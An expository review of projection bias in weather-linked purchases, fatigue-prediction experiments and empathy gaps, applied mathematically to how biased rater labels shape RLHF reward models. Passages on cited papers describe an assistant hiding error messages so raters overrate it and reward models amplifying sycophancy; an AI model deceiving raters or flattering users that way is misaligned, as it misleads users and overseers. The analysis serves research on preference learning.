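The cinema study tested whether sunshine makes customers think mainly about how pleasant a fine evening would be. If so, sunshine should increase orders most when the forecast for the film is good. But its effect was almost the same for good and bad forecasts, which favours projection bias over this version of salience. The evidence is not decisive. The estimated difference was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.18, compared with a main effect of 0.53, so the test could have missed a difference of more than half the main effect.

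No comparable test exists for the car results. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, the journal article by Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), lists present bias, projection bias and salience as possible influences in its abstract. In *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, the researchers attribute the results to "projection bias or salience". The summary also reports that people traded in convertibles much sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell. That is good evidence of regret, but either projection bias or salience could lead to a purchase the buyer later regrets.

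More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) studied household appliances, including air conditioners, in *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*. In the version published in 2024, they report that daily weather affects what people buy, and they discuss salience as a framework that could also account for projection bias.

None of these weather studies can fully separate mistakes about future tastes from mistakes about future weather. Busse and colleagues don't try to, although they think mistakes about weather are less likely because weather information is so easy to find. Buchheim and Kolaska asked cinema-goers what weather they expected, but on only 13 days, too few to separate the two. Phone contracts avoid this problem. In *Cellular Service Demand* (2011), Grubb and Osborne compared the plans people chose with their later bills and found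 that customers underestimated how much their taste for calling would vary from month to month. Grubb and Osborne call this projection bias. But the same customers also underestimated their average taste for calling, and the basic formula for projection bias doesn't predict that everyone will err in the same direction.

### From buyers to raters

People's present state evidently affects their choices even when they have money at stake or are experienced. A paid rater comparing two holiday plans has no money at stake and will never take either holiday, so there is little reason to expect her to be more careful than someone buying a car.

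The size of the effect is harder to apply to raters. Weather influences who goes shopping and what they remember to buy, but a paid rater sees both plans whatever the weather. Some of the extra coat sales may come from reminders and half-hearted buyers, neither of which would affect her label. A hot day could still make the lake in one plan stand out to her. She may also be easier to sway than a car buyer, because two answers from the same model can be so similar that a slight preference decides between them.

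Purchase records also contain a second decision, made later and often in different weather, when customers return a coat, trade in a car or don't use a cinema ticket. Preference labels don't come with a later decision like this. If a developer recorded when and where raters worked, it could check whether hot days shift their choices towards lake holidays, much as Busse and colleagues did for convertibles. Such a shift would be rater-state bias, but to find out whether the raters had mispredicted how anyone would feel on the holiday, the developer would have to ask the people who went.

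## Experiments on people judging for someone else

A paid rater usually has to predict what a stranger will value, while the employees choosing snacks and the customers ordering coats were predicting for themselves. Judging for a stranger might reduce the bias, since the rater isn't predicting her own appetite, or increase it, since she has to guess someone else's tastes as well as imagine another state. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2024) came closest to testing this under a rater's working conditions. Participants did dull work on a screen and then predicted how willing others would be to do more of it.

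### Predicting a stranger's willingness to work

The researchers recruited 1,566 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The task was to count how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters. Each round took about 75 seconds.

One group, the "workers", did some compulsory rounds and then stated how many more they would do for a fixed bonus. Of these workers, 303 answered after 5 rounds, when they were fairly fresh, and 299 answered after 20, when they were tired. A computer then drew a random number. If it was no higher than the worker's answer, she did the drawn number of rounds and received the bonus. Otherwise she did no more work and got no bonus. This gave workers no reason to overstate or understate their answers. On average, fresh workers would do 21.3 more rounds for $2, and tired workers would do 20.4 for $3, so the tired workers wanted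 50% more money for slightly less work.

Another 666 people, the "predictors", guessed these averages. They did the same 20 rounds themselves, and some made their first guess after round 5 and others after round 20. They knew whether they were guessing about people who had done 5 rounds or 20. They earned 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the true average.

| | Workers' average answer | Average guess, predictors in the same state | Average first guess, predictors in the other state |
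|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh workers, for $2 | 21.3 rounds | 21.6 | 16.9 |
| Tired workers, for $3 | 20.4 rounds | 19.9 | 30.7 |

The average guess was almost right when predictor and worker were both fresh or both tired. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness to work by 50%, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21%. These figures come from the manuscript version, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023). The abstract of the journal article reports the same pattern without percentages.

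Individual guesses were much less accurate than the averages. Even fresh predictors guessing about fresh workers missed by 11 rounds on average, but some guessed too high and others too low, so their errors cancelled out. Collecting more guesses would average out this scatter, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error in one direction caused by tiredness.

### Projection or ignorance of the task

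The 50% error can't all be projection, because the fresh predictors had never done 20 rounds and may not have known how tedious the counting would become. The tired predictors had been fresh about 20 minutes earlier, and the researchers had interrupted them then to say they would later guess about people who had stopped at that point. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch therefore treat the 21% error as the cleaner measure of projection.

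They then assume that projection also caused a 21% error among the fresh predictors, which leaves 29 of the 50 percentage points to be explained by ignorance of the task. The split changes if α is assumed to be the same in both directions, because the basic formula then moves both guesses by the same amount, not by the same percentage. Tired predictors guessed 2.2 rounds per dollar too low and fresh predictors 3.4 too high, so projection would explain about two thirds of the fresh predictors' error instead of two fifths.

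The strongest evidence of projection comes from 223 predictors who guessed twice about workers who had done only 5 rounds. After doing 5 rounds themselves, the predictors guessed 21.6 on average, which was nearly right. After 20 rounds, they lowered their average guess to 17.4, although they had learned nothing new from the extra work about how it feels to have done only 5. The number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about 26%.

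This result also helps to answer the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who pointed out that it can be rational to treat your own taste as evidence about other people's when you know little else about them. But a predictor who reasoned that way about fresh workers should have relied on how she felt after round 5, not after round 20.

Another possibility is that tired predictors were wrong about what fresh workers knew. By round 20, a predictor has learned how unpleasant the counting becomes, and she may forget that someone at round 5 hasn't found out yet. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch doubt that this explains much, because fresh workers seemed to have a fair idea of what was coming. After round 5, another group of 298 workers predicted that they would accept 22.1 more rounds for $3 once they had done 20, which is close to the 20.4 that the separate group of tired workers accepted. However, when the 298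 reached round 20, they accepted only 17.0. By that comparison, fresh workers knew less about what was coming, and a mistake about their knowledge could explain more of the error.

The 21% figure also depends on who made the guesses. It comes from 222 predictors who made no guess until they were tired. Another 221 had already made the high guess of 30.7 about tired workers. When they later guessed about fresh workers while tired, they averaged 22.5, slightly above the truth. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the earlier number raised the later one. Across all three groups of predictors, the underestimate was only 11%. Looking at the 222 is the right way to isolate the effect of tiredness, but raters make many judgments in a row, so their earlier answers might also influence their later ones.

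The researchers also measured projection by how closely tired predictors' guesses followed their own willingness to work. The estimated weight on the predictor's own current taste was 0.23. This weight is roughly comparable to α, and it rises to 0.41 if the researchers assume that the unpleasantness of the work grows faster as the rounds add up.

### Are people worse at predicting for strangers?

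The 298 workers who predicted their own willingness overestimated it by 30% (22.1 rounds against 17.0), while fresh predictors overestimated strangers' willingness by 50%. The error may be larger for strangers because a predictor can project her lasting tastes onto them as well as her current state. For example, someone who has always enjoyed repetitive work may forget that others hate it.

But the difference between 30% and 50% is weak evidence that projection is stronger when people predict for a stranger. People probably know less about how a stranger will react to tedious work than about how they will react themselves, so ignorance may account for more of the 50%. The 30% is also uncertain, because the forecasts of the 298 were only 8% too high compared with the tired workers who had made no forecast. For some reason, people who had forecast their willingness were less willing to work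 afterwards, even though they could earn a bonus by matching their forecast.

More confident predictors were no better at avoiding the error. Predictors who said at least once that they were "extremely confident" changed their first guess by about 27% after becoming tired, while the others changed theirs by about 15%.

### Lost hikers

In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) offer an explanation for why a predictor's tiredness might affect her guess about a stranger's willingness to work, even though the two are unrelated. They propose that people first imagine how they would feel in the stranger's situation, then adjust for how the stranger differs from them. Any mistake in the first judgment carries over into the second.

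In a 2003 study at a university gym, people read about three hikers lost in the woods without food or water, either just before or just after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Before exercising, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% after exercising. When people imagined themselves in the hikers' place, 61% thought thirst would bother them more before exercising and 92% did after. In a statistical model, exercise affected predictions about the hikers only through what people predicted for themselves. That fits the two-judgment account, in which people first predict their own feelings and then use that prediction to judge someone else's. But people gave both answers in the same survey, so the model can't establish which answer influenced the other.

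The hikers study shows that a temporary state can change a judgment about someone else, but it has no correct answer to compare the judgments with. The people who had just exercised may even have been more accurate, since thirst becomes dangerous much sooner than hunger. Exercise may also have just reminded them of thirst. The counting experiment is better evidence of an error because the researchers knew what the workers had chosen.

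Projection seems to depend on whom people are thinking about. The 2013 review describes a similar study by O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), in which people answering outdoors in a Michigan winter were more likely to say that a lost hiker would suffer from the cold. The effect disappeared when the hiker's politics were the opposite of the participant's. Raters might therefore project their state less onto users who seem very unlike them, though they wouldn't necessarily predict those users' tastes better. The strength of the state also matters. In *Projection of visceral needs*, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017) found that people projected their thirst onto others more when it was strong and they had not been able to quench it.

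### Owners, buyers and their agents

Neither money nor knowledge of the bias came close to removing the error in the coffee mug experiments reported in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000). In the experiment described earlier, half of the 43 participants could earn a $2 bonus for guessing the other side's average price to within 50 cents. They were wrong by $1.87 on average, compared with $2.28 for those without the bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, some of the students had attended a lecture about the effect, illustrated with a mug experiment. They were wrong by $1.54, compared with $1.17 for students who had not been taught about it. Both comparisons were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

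In another experiment, 26 people acted as buyers' agents. Each had $10 from an imaginary client, made one offer to a mug owner, and could keep what was left if the owner accepted. The agents offered $4.92 on average, while owners wanted $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents, but would have earned $2.15 if they had all offered $6.50. Agents have a reason to bid low, so their offers aren't pure predictions of what owners would accept, but these offers were too low even for someone who cared only about profit.

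People didn't necessarily learn from a failed deal why it had failed. In a later experiment, agents and owners whose deals failed rated the other person's greed as a more likely explanation than the effect of owning or not owning a mug.

In the final experiment, some agents received a mug of their own before they made an offer. They offered $6.24 on average, compared with $5.36 from agents without a mug, and they also named a higher price for selling a mug themselves. This supports the idea that people predict for others by imagining themselves in the same position. The predictions themselves are weaker evidence, because agents with a mug estimated the owner's price at $5.35 and agents without one at $4.90, a difference that was not statistically significant.

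### Projecting lasting tastes onto AI

People can also project tastes that don't depend on a passing state. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make decisions about bets, delayed payments and sharing money, and to play simple strategic games. The participants then predicted GPT-4o's average choice when acting for a human user, and earned a bonus for accuracy. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, for example, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49.

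Generous people also expected the model to be more generous. Across the four sharing problems, participants predicted that the model would give away 0.35 to 0.49 more tokens for each extra token they gave away themselves. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their own answers. It was about as strong in people who often used AI tools as in people who rarely used them.

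The follow-up is more relevant to raters, because its 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of the model's. Participants who gave away one more token predicted that others would give 0.47 to 0.59 tokens more. The predictions were still fairly accurate on average, with participants giving away 20 of the 100 tokens and predicting that others would give 24.

These results show how projection can distort individual judgments while barely changing the average. Generous people guess too high and less generous people too low, so their errors largely cancel. Raters' errors would cancel in this way only if their tastes were, on average, similar to those of users. He and colleagues did not vary anyone's state, so their experiment measures the projection of lasting tastes, not of a temporary condition such as tiredness.

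### How far this applies to rating text

No one in these experiments compared two pieces of text, so applying the results to preference labels involves some guesswork. The counting experiment tested only one state, fatigue, with a very simple task. Predictors who were tired of counting guessed how willing others were to count. It is less clear that a rater who is tired of labelling would misjudge how much a stranger wants to do something else, such as study or go on a walking holiday.

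Predictors also gave a number, whereas a rater usually chooses between two answers. Suppose a student asks for a revision timetable, and the assistant offers one with six hours of work a day and another with three. A tired rater may underestimate how much the student can manage after a good night's sleep, and so prefer the easier timetable. If both timetables were equally demanding, her tiredness might not change which one she chose.

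The predictors had some advantages that a rater lacks. They knew how many rounds the workers had done, most had already experienced the state they were guessing about, and the researchers paid them according to what the workers had chosen. A rater may not know whether the student is rested or exhausted, and is unlikely to find out whether the timetable worked.

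## What a reward model learns from biased predictions: the mathematics

Projection bias changes what a rater predicts, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns her prediction into a probability of choosing one answer over another. Substituting the formula for projection bias into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the score that a reward model would learn from her labels. The derivation below, including the conditions under which errors cancel, does not come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented unless the text names a source.

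### From a biased prediction to a biased score

Let d(s) be the true difference in value between answers A and B in state s, that is, u(A, s) − u(B, s). A rater who is in state s′ and predicts for a later state s makes the same kind of error about both answers, so she perceives the difference as

d̃ = (1 − α) d(s) + α d(s′)

If she chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, she prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d̃).

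In the January holiday example, let A be the Norwegian lakes and B the Spanish beach. On the 0-to-10 scale used earlier, the lakes were better by 3 in August and worse by 6 in January. Bradley-Terry scores have their own scale, so suppose that six points of enjoyment equal one point of score. Then d(later) = 0.5 and d(now) = −1, and with α = 0.4

d̃ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1

Raters who predicted correctly would choose the lakes 62% of the time, but raters with this bias choose them about 48% of the time. A reward model trained on many such labels learns to give the lakes a reward 0.1 lower than the beach, so it ranks the beach first. More labels from the same raters won't correct this, because the 0.1 difference accurately describes how they choose.

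In general, the ranking reverses when α exceeds d(later) / (d(later) − d(now)), which is again one third here. Many of the estimates in earlier sections fall between 0.23 and about 0.5, so a bias of realistic size might reverse the ranking or only narrow the lakes' lead. At 0.23, the lakes would still win 54% of the labels. If the lakes had also been more attractive in January, no value of α could have reversed the ranking.

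*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives a parallel result for raters who lack information. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages, while the rater sees only a log. The paper assumes that the rater compares how well she believes each attempt went, and shows that standard RLHF then learns the believed value instead of the true one. The same algebra applies when the rater compares predicted values instead of believed ones.

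One of their theorems also applies here. If training on the raters' estimates produces an assistant that is truly worse than the best one, its answers must be more overrated on average than the best assistant's, or less underrated, or both. This is because the raters estimate its value to be at least as high while its true value is lower, so the estimate must exceed the true value by more or fall short of it by less. With α = 0.4, the January rater predicts 6 out of 10 for a beach that will be worth 4, and 5.4 for lakes that will be worth 7. An assistant that switches from lakes to beaches drops an answer she underrates and adopts one she overrates. But while a fuller log would help the rater in the software example, more information may not help the January rater, who may already know how hot August will be.

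### When the errors cancel

Some raters are cold or tired when they compare responses, and others are not. Take the student who asks for a revision timetable, and let A be six hours a day and B three. A's score is 2 points higher than B's on days when she is rested and 1 point lower on days when she is tired. If she has equal numbers of each kind of day, A's score is 0.5 points higher on average.

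Loewenstein and colleagues assume that someone who doesn't know her future state makes a biased prediction for each possible state and then averages them by probability. For raters predicting on the student's behalf with α = 0.4, this gives

rested rater: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1

tired rater: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.1

If half of the raters are rested, their predictions average 0.5, which is exactly right. More generally, the error in the average prediction is

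α × (average of d over the raters' present states − average of d over the users' later states)

The errors cancel when raters' present states have the same distribution as users' later states. Variety alone isn't enough. If four fifths of the raters are tired, the average prediction falls to 0.14. If all of them are tired, it falls to −0.1, so the reward model scores the shorter timetable higher.

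Even with matching states, the learned score is slightly off because the reward model learns from choices, and the logistic curve that links predictions to choices isn't a straight line. An option with a lead of 1.1 is chosen 75% of the time, and one with a lead of −0.1 is chosen 47.5% of the time. The average of these rates is 61.3%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.46 rather than 0.5, the average of the two leads.

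That loss is small, but the curve can cause a larger one when one group feels strongly. Once a rater is nearly certain to choose an answer, caring about it twice as much barely changes her labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be when users have different lasting tastes and each follows her own Bradley-Terry model. In their worst case, a small minority cares greatly about one answer, and everyone else slightly prefers any of the others. For the right group sizes, every answer wins half of its comparisons, although the minority's favourite has a much higher average value. If the strongest possible preference leads someone to choose her favourite 99.3% of the time, the minority's favourite can have about 2.5 times the average value of the others, and no method that gets one choice from each user can reliably find it. The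 same arithmetic would apply to a rare state in which an answer matters greatly, as travel insurance advice does to someone who later falls ill.

Cancellation also depends on α being the same in every state. Suppose that tired people are bad at imagining being rested (α = 0.6), while rested people are fairly good at imagining being tired (α = 0.2). Tired raters then predict a lead of −0.4 for the longer timetable, and rested raters predict 0.8. With equal numbers of each, the average prediction is 0.2, while the true lead is 0.5.

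Voluntary ratings have a further problem, similar to one that Loewenstein and colleagues analyse for shoppers. In their model, a shopper with a single chance to buy something durable is equally likely to err in either direction, depending on how she feels that day. A shopper who can return repeatedly is prone to buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to make her buy. Say a tent gives an average of 1 unit of enjoyment a day for 100 days and costs the equivalent of 120, so she shouldn't buy it. If α = 0.4, then on a day when the tent appeals to her twice as much as usual, she values it at 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140 and buys it.

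A paid rater labels whatever comes up on her screen, like a buyer who has only one chance to buy. A ChatGPT user chooses when to press the thumbs-up button, and she probably presses it more often in some moods than in others. The ratings could therefore over-represent those moods even if users' states balance out over a year.

### When the request reveals the later state

So far the reward model has had no information about the student's later state. Some requests supply it: she might mention that she will be revising after night shifts. The reward model can then learn a separate lead for each later state. Leaving the curve aside, that lead is

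(1 − α) d(s) + α × (average of d over the raters' present states)

The second term is the same for every student, so only the first differs between rested and tired students, and in it the true difference is multiplied by (1 − α). With α = 0.4 and an equal mix of rested and tired raters, the learned lead of the longer timetable is 1.4 for a rested student and −0.4 for a tired one, while the true values are 2 and −1. The reward model therefore learns a difference of 1.8 points between the two states instead of the true 3.

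An assistant trained on these scores would adapt too little to what users say about their circumstances. It would often still make the right recommendation, as it does for both of these students, but it would go wrong in closer cases. If a mildly tired student would be better off with the shorter timetable by 0.2, the reward model scores the longer one higher by 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.08, so the assistant recommends too much work. Matching the raters' states to the users' makes the scores right for the average student but leaves this error for individuals.

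A researcher could not detect the problem from the labels alone, because biased raters judging for students whose tastes vary by 3 points produce the same pattern as unbiased raters judging for students whose tastes vary by 1.8 points.

### Three answers and a voting rule

A reward model ranks two answers by which one wins more often, but with three or more it has to combine results from different pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how it does this when labels depend on hidden context. The paper's examples of hidden context include the month of the year, which would cover the January rater.

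*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, meaning the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. Training adjusts each answer's score until the average win rate the model predicts for it equals the average win rate in the labels. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as the actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real reward models will match this ranking only approximately.

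Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three unnamed options, which could be holidays whose value depends on the weather:

| Plan | Value | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 in the warmest 60% of weather, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| City break | 3, but 1 in the coldest 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Cottage | Always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Each rater picks whichever plan is better in her own weather. The beach beats each of the other plans 60% of the time, and the city break beats the cottage 90% of the time. The reward model ranks the city break first, although the beach is worth more than twice as much on average and wins most direct comparisons between the two.

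The cottage causes this result even though nobody should choose it. Without it, the beach would win by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the ranking depends on which answers are in the comparison set. For example, if the set contains many cottage plans, the city break gets more easy wins.

No rater makes a mistaken prediction in this example, because each rater's own weather is the weather that counts. To add projection bias, suppose that the holiday weather is unknown and that the raters' present weather has the same spread. With α = 0.4, a rater on a cold day predicts 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6 for the beach, which is still higher than her predictions for the city break (at most 2.88) and the cottage (2). Every rater picks the beach, and the reward model gets the ranking right. The city break ranks first only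 if α is above about 0.76. Projection as strong as in the snack or coat studies wouldn't cause this failure, but the near-complete projection suggested by the small study of heroin craving could.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds random variation to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. Weather doesn't fit that condition well, because a cold day makes the beach look better and the lakes look worse.

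In general, no method can recover average values from choices alone. Suppose one answer is always worth 0, and another is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, averaging 1. Raters would choose the second answer half the time. They would do the same if its values were 1 and −3, even though its average would then be −1. This is why the paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, aims to detect hidden context rather than recover the average.

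Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also discard information before training, keeping only the majority's choice for each pair and treating the rest as noise. In the January example, where 52% of labels favour the beach, the majority of a large enough panel of raters would almost always choose the beach, so a near tie would look like a clear preference.

### From labels to the assistant's answers

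A biased score matters to users only if it changes what the assistant writes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace an error through the three steps of RLHF. They consider raters under sustained stress, who might come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Rater-state bias needn't involve any prediction about the future, but their equations apply to any shift in the labels. The paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it, and its numbers are illustrative.

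Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the altered state, which changes their probability of preferring answer A from p to p + δ. The overall probability then changes from p to p + fδ. If 20% of labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 3 points.

A reward model that fits the shifted labels exactly then changes A's lead by

Δr = ln[(p + fδ) / (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

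A rise from 50% to 53% gives Δr ≈ 0.12. The same 3-point rise produces a much larger Δr near the ends of the scale, where going from 95% to 98% gives Δr ≈ 0.95. However, a state that makes an answer a little more attractive will usually change δ less when almost everyone already prefers that answer.

When the penalty is weak, policy optimisation can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the assistant's answers. It multiplies the odds of the assistant writing A instead of B by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the penalty weight, written as β in the first section. A Δr of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 1.13 when λ = 1 and by 3.3 when λ = 0.1. If the assistant would otherwise have written the two answers equally often, A's share becomes 53% with λ = 1 and 77% with λ = 0.1.

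A large change in the odds doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour, though. The holiday example shows the difference, if the starting model proposes the lakes and the beach equally often and nothing else:

| Raters | Learned lead of the lakes | Lakes' share, λ = 1 | Lakes' share, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict correctly | 0.50 | 62% | 99% |
| 20% have January's bias | 0.38 | 59% | 98% |
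| All have January's bias | −0.10 | 48% | 27% |

With the weak penalty, bias in a fifth of the raters cuts the odds in favour of the lakes by more than two-thirds, but their share falls only from 99% to 98%. The lakes still have the higher score, and strong optimisation makes the assistant choose the higher-scoring option nearly every time. The damage is severe when the bias reverses the ranking, as in the bottom row, so small biases should matter most for answers that are close in value.

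Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also separate the size of a shift from the correlation between raters. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may make similar errors. In one of their examples, 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of labels by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are as informative as about 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the average shift, which is still fδ.

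Correlation makes that shift harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of a 50% share is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 3-point shift would be barely detectable. If correlation reduces those labels to the equivalent of 48 independent ones, the standard error rises to 7.2 points and the shift would be too small to detect. A shared bad week could also move the labels by several points in either direction, even if such weeks averaged out over time. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the figure of 48 only illustrates how quickly information could be lost.

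### Which behaviours optimisation amplifies

An assistant can write far more than two answers to a request. To predict whether training will make it recommend beaches more often, we have to compare the scores of all the beach plans it might write with the scores of all its other possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the exact condition under which training makes a behaviour more frequent in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, but the theorem covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

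Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(score/λ) is higher for answers that show the behaviour than for answers that don't, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model writes it. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share of the starting model's answers, so biased scores cannot make a model recommend beaches if it never did so before training.

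When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to comparing average scores. When it is weak, a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose half of the starting model's plans are for beaches. Nine in ten of these score 0, and the tenth, which describes warm sand very well, scores 3. All other plans score 0.5. Beach plans have the lower average score, 0.3, and with λ = 10 their share falls to just below 50%. With λ = 1, their share rises to 64%, though a developer who checked only the average scores would expect it to fall.

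Shapira and colleagues then connect the scores to the labels. When the penalty is strong, whether a behaviour becomes more common depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an answer showing it to one that doesn't. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the behaviour becomes more common when this average is positive. In the derivation with α, the log-odds are the biased differences d̃, so beach plans become more common if the bias makes them look better on average across all such pairs.

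Beach plans can win most comparisons and still have slightly negative average log-odds. This happens if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They win 54% overall, but the tenth pair's log-odds are negative and large enough to outweigh the other nine.

Labels from raters in different states usually won't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the curved average in the timetable example showed. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the raters' lean is large compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if every preference probability is between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 1 percentage point on average, average log-odds above 0.11 guarantee that the behaviour gets the higher average score.

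The paper also tests the link between scores and behaviour. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others.

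This supports the step from a biased score to biased behaviour, at least when a reward model selects among finished answers. It is weaker evidence that biased labels produce a biased score, since the researchers didn't vary the labels behind those reward models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the request and rates the answers, because her misconceptions will affect both. Projection bias might follow a similar pattern, since someone who plans and rates a summer holiday in the same cold week is influenced by the cold both times.

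## Evidence on preference labels and reward models

The calculations so far show what a reward model would learn if the rater's current state affected the labels. To test whether it affects real labels, a researcher would need to have raters in different states compare answers whose benefits come later, and then find out how well the answers worked for the people who followed them. Training a reward model on the labels would show how much of the error it learns. No one appears to have published such a study, and existing research covers only parts of it.

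### A proposed audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters come to favour comforting answers, and they propose an audit to look for signs of this. Public reports describe strain among data workers, including repeated exposure to violent material and little support, but these reports mainly concern content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that direct evidence for preference ranking "remains limited".

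They make five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally | Records of individual raters, which are private |
| 2. Models show this validating style most on requests about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions | Answers from public models |
| 3. Models whose raters and working conditions differed diverge most on emotional requests | Answers from models known to differ in this way |
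| 4. On requests about distress, affected models validate much more than they redirect the user to coping strategies or other help | As for prediction 3 |
| 5. On requests at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models lean towards support | As for prediction 3 |

Only the first prediction is about labels. The others concern traces in finished models, where a warm style could also come from the company's intentions or the model's standing instructions. The first also needs care, because if experienced raters receive different kinds of request, their preferences could change with exposure even if their state had no effect.

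The planned pilot would test the measurements by comparing three versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of training. It would use 200 requests and five answers to each. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in the second stage, so the pilot would provide little evidence about human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it cannot show whether anyone's state caused a difference.

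They also suggest controlled studies, subject to ethical review, that would compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions. These would be much closer to a direct test, but a positive result would establish only rater-state bias, since a strained rater may simply like comforting text more. To find projection bias, the researchers would need requests from people who will later be in a different state, such as a student who is exhausted today but will be revising after a week's rest.

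### When raters change their minds

If a rater's state affects her labels, she should sometimes judge the same pair of answers differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often raters' judgments changed in this way. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were judging on their own behalf, as ordinary users do. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant.

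Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use for testing their model. Standard RLHF usually gives both kinds of label the same weight.

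These rates don't require any change of state. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with fixed tastes who picks her favourite with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This gives 73.9% when p is about 85%, and 58.6% when p is about 71%. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would lower the rates further even if their tastes hadn't changed. The study didn't record how tired or cheerful anyone was, so it can't separate the effect of a state from ordinary noise. A high rate would not have ruled out bias, because a rater who always works when tired could give the same biased label every time.

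In other labelling tasks, people's behaviour changes as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell most steeply in the later batches. They may have been labelling without much thought, but a batch of more similar texts would also produce longer runs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image annotator who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this person from 2,571 as an extreme case, so the example is little evidence of how common such a decline is.

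*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label passages from research papers, and one of the labels, "annoying", is closer to a judgment of taste. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of recent passages annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. A worse mood on the second day could explain the increase, but so could knowing the first batch's results, which the researchers had already analysed. A general rise in irritation also wouldn't bias a choice between two answers if it made both look worse by the same amount.

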